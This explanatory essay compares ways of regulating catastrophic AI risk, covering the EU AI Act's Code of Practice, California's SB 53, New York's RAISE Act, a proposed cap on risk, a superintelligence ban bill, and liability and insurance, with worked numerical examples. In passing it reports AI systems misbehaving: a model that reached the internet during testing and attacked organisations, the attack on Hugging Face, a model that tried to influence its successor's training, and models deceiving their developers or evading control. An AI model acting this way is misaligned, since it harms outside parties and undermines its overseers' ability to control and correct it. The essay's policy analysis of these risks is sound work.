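The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The decision to go ahead with a model has four steps:

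1. Under Measure 3.4, the company estimates the probability and severity of each large-scale ("systemic") risk. It can use numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or words such as "unlikely" and "high".
2. Under Measure 4.1, it sorts each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and why this is good enough.
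3. It adds a safety margin, also under Measure 4.1. The margin allows for later gains in capability, tests that missed some of the model's abilities, and safeguards that people get round.
4. Under Measure 4.2, it proceeds only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or hold back the model.

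The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk or for the margin. Suppose two companies have identical models, each with an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe. The first company accepts up to 2% and multiplies its estimate by a margin of 1.5, so its model passes at 1.5%. The second accepts only 0.1%, so its model fails. Both companies have followed the four steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reject the first company's justification, but it has no official number to compare the company's figures with.

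Even so, the Code is stricter than most companies' own policies. It covers overall risk as well as each separate risk, and companies setting a margin must consider how accurate similar assessments have been. For a company relying on forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which were usually within a factor of ten, this would mean a margin of roughly a factor of ten. The company must also give the AI Office a report justifying its decision and listing foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This report is close to a safety case, though the Code doesn't require the company to wait for approval.

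The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. On that basis, it calls only for companies to extrapolate current trends when they list possible risks. This could lengthen the list, but it doesn't settle what a company should do when its estimated failure rate ranges from 0% to 3%.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

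### The Commission's first test

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of advanced models, fine them up to 3% of yearly sales, and restrict their models' access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

The fine may be too small to change a decision. Suppose the hypothetical company has yearly sales of 100 units, so the largest fine is 3 units. When the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the company's own earnings are on average 7.9 units higher with full release than with restricted release. It would therefore choose full release even if it were certain to be fined. Losing the European market could cost it much more than the fine.

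The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which Anthropic's model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. They could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

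The Act exempts research, and the exemption may cover both incidents because they happened during tests. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risk during development too. If the exemption covers internal tests, the Commission could enforce that promise only once a model is close to release, which would be too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

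Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. But this duty depends on how regulators interpret one definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

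This definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe might both be "material", and the law forbids neither. It also treats a risk of 51 deaths the same as a risk of a million, because both are above the minimum. A model that killed ten people in each of 100 separate incidents would fall outside the definition, even though it caused 1,000 deaths.

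The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power could avoid the law.

A covered developer must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of the bill, which set the threshold at 100 deaths, did not prescribe particular standards for these frameworks. The final version also lets the developer set its own capability thresholds.

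Developers also have to follow their frameworks, so California can penalise a company for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows changes like Anthropic's move in February from a fixed limit to a comparison of risks and benefits. It also makes vague promises safer for companies than precise ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "low" than a promise to keep it below 0.1%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' latest frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

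California's Attorney General enforces SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. But the state also gets some information directly from large developers, which must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

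The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach. Governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed, so SB 53 collects evidence for better rules later. This argument is good for harms that start small but weaker for catastrophes, because legislators may not see persuasive evidence until a catastrophe has happened.

Near misses could provide earlier evidence, but developers don't have to report many of them. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally must be catastrophic to be reportable, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk. In August, OpenAI asked California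 to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with other state bills. They all set high thresholds for catastrophe, ranging from more than 50 to more than 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

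Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators, then dropped the idea. Illinois included this requirement in a law it approved this year. None of the three states' laws includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while those close to what companies already do have passed.

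### Washington and London

The US government has restricted AI models even without a law that sets a limit on risk. According to CSIS, it used export controls on June 12 to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such an order can work quickly, but companies can't plan for it unless they know what level of risk would trigger it.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no penalties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

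Britain requires nuclear operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but no dedicated AI law requires the same of AI developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### A government cap on risk

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a numerical cap on the risk each AI company may pose. Outside assessors with the same access as the company's employees would estimate its risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below the cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) rates this the best of its four options if a government does it well, but recommends starting with simpler measures,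 such as a temporary pause.

Their example is a cap of 1% a month on the existential risk each company may create, which includes human extinction and permanent loss of control to AI. They derived the figure from their estimates that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, that a cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, and that three companies would share the risk. They did not base it on what the public would accept, and they stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

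Lifland and colleagues admit that this limit is enormously high compared with aviation's. Three companies at 1% a month would together have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If that catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be about 3,000 times the British limit of one in 10,000. The cap would also let the invented company release to everyone even if its catastrophe meant extinction, because a 1% chance over a year is only about 0.08% a month.

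A monthly cap on risk also doesn't limit total risk. At 1% a month each, the three companies together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe after about 17 months and 60% after 30. A company that slows down to meet the cap spends more months taking risks, so the government would need to limit total risk as well.

The main argument for the cap is that it rewards companies for lowering risk, however they do it. A company could use a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power, or withdraw a model after it found that the model had tried to influence its successor's training. A rule that only slowed research would give the company less reason to do either.

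A government rule can also bind every competitor at once. In Gan's model, three racing companies go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three face the same limit on the computing power they use for research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, the chance is still 57%. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of each company's computing power lowers the chance only to 54%, because companies respond by racing faster.

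These results support common rules in general more than this particular cap, because Gan's rule limits research, not estimated risk. The model's figures of 18 months and 75% also come from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent evidence that the danger is that high. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the chance to about 4%.

The cap's biggest weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2.4%. The average is 0.93%, so the company passes, although one assessor thinks its risk is more than twice the limit. If the third assessor had said 2.7%, the company would have failed. Whoever chooses the assessors could therefore decide the result. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure assessors, and warn that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it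 dislikes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes a system that would partly address this. The government would set binding standards on a fixed schedule and could issue emergency orders, which courts would promptly review. Judges can check whether officials acted fairly, but they can't tell any better than the assessors whether the risk is 0.9% or 1.1%.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that no existing law lets the government impose such limits, and that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third pointed out that companies now give outside assessors access voluntarily and can withdraw it, while bank examiners have a legal right to enter. This last problem seems the easiest to fix, and a legal right of access would be useful even without a cap.

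### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

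A ban only requires regulators to decide whether it covers a system, so nobody has to estimate a small probability for each model. The invented company would hold back under expected value if the chance of catastrophe were above 3.56%, and Lifland and colleagues' example has a 40% chance even with a cap. Anyone who believes a figure like that, and thinks a ban would remove most of the risk, can justify the ban with expected value, without relying on maximin.

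Whether an American ban would remove most of the risk depends on other countries. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The delay would be shorter than the ban unless China also stopped, but governments could use the year to negotiate or improve security.

Legislators would also have to decide which precursors to ban. Reason objects that a broad list could outlaw useful systems that already exist, but a narrow one could let a company build what the law is meant to prevent before anyone noticed. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that precautionary rules in general give little guidance on what to regulate because they respond to uncertain risks. It adds that strict rules can delay benefits and push development to countries with less oversight.

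A ban also treats a system with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe the same as one with a 10% chance, so developers gain nothing by making a banned system safer. Legislators could allow exceptions for systems that developers had shown to be safe, but regulators would then have to estimate the risk after all.

Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. To enforce it, inspectors would have to recognise when a model was doing AI research. Lifland and colleagues think inspectors could learn to do this.

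### Liability and insurance

Governments can also make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave each company to decide how careful to be. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. California, by contrast, dropped liability provisions from SB 53 before passing it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

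Liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so a company has less reason to be cautious about harm that would exceed its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the invented company plans a full release with a 3% chance of catastrophe, and a safeguard costing 10 units would lower the chance to 2.5%. Since a catastrophe does 5,000 units of harm, the safeguard prevents 25 units of harm on average and is well worth buying. But the company is worth 500 units and can pay no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only 2.5 units on average. It would buy the safeguard only if it had more than 2,000 units to lose.

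Strict liability may even give this company less reason to be careful than negligence law, under which it would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care. If a court would count the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes an expected payment of 15 units (3% of 500), which is more than the safeguard costs. But a negligence rule requires courts to know what reasonable care means for a new kind of model, and victims to prove that the company fell short.

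Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the insurer can pay. If the 3% is an annual probability, a policy covering the full 5,000 units would cost at least 150 units a year. The safeguard would cut the premium by 25 units, so the company would buy the safeguard if it went ahead. But it would not go ahead, because the premium is far more than it could earn. It would also reject restricted release, the best option overall, because it keeps only 30% of the benefits but would pay to insure all of the risk.

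Insurers can also run out of money. An insurer with only 1,000 units would pay at most 30 on average, and the safeguard lowers this by 5. If the premium also falls by 5, the company again has no reason to buy the safeguard.

A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog mentions a proposal for an insurer, jointly owned by the AI companies, that would also enforce safety standards. If five companies worth 500 units each backed it with their full value, the insurer could pay 2,500. The safeguard would then save 12.5 units, just enough to justify its cost. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others, because one company's catastrophe could ruin them all.

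The government could cover losses too large for any private insurer. But if it did so for free, premiums would no longer reflect those losses, and companies would have less reason to prevent them.

Insurers would also have to set a price without any record of catastrophes. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that they can, because the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would at least give outsiders estimates from people experienced in pricing rare disasters, though the estimates could still vary enormously. For the invented company's full release, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe implies a premium of 5 units, and a 10% chance implies 500, the company's entire value.
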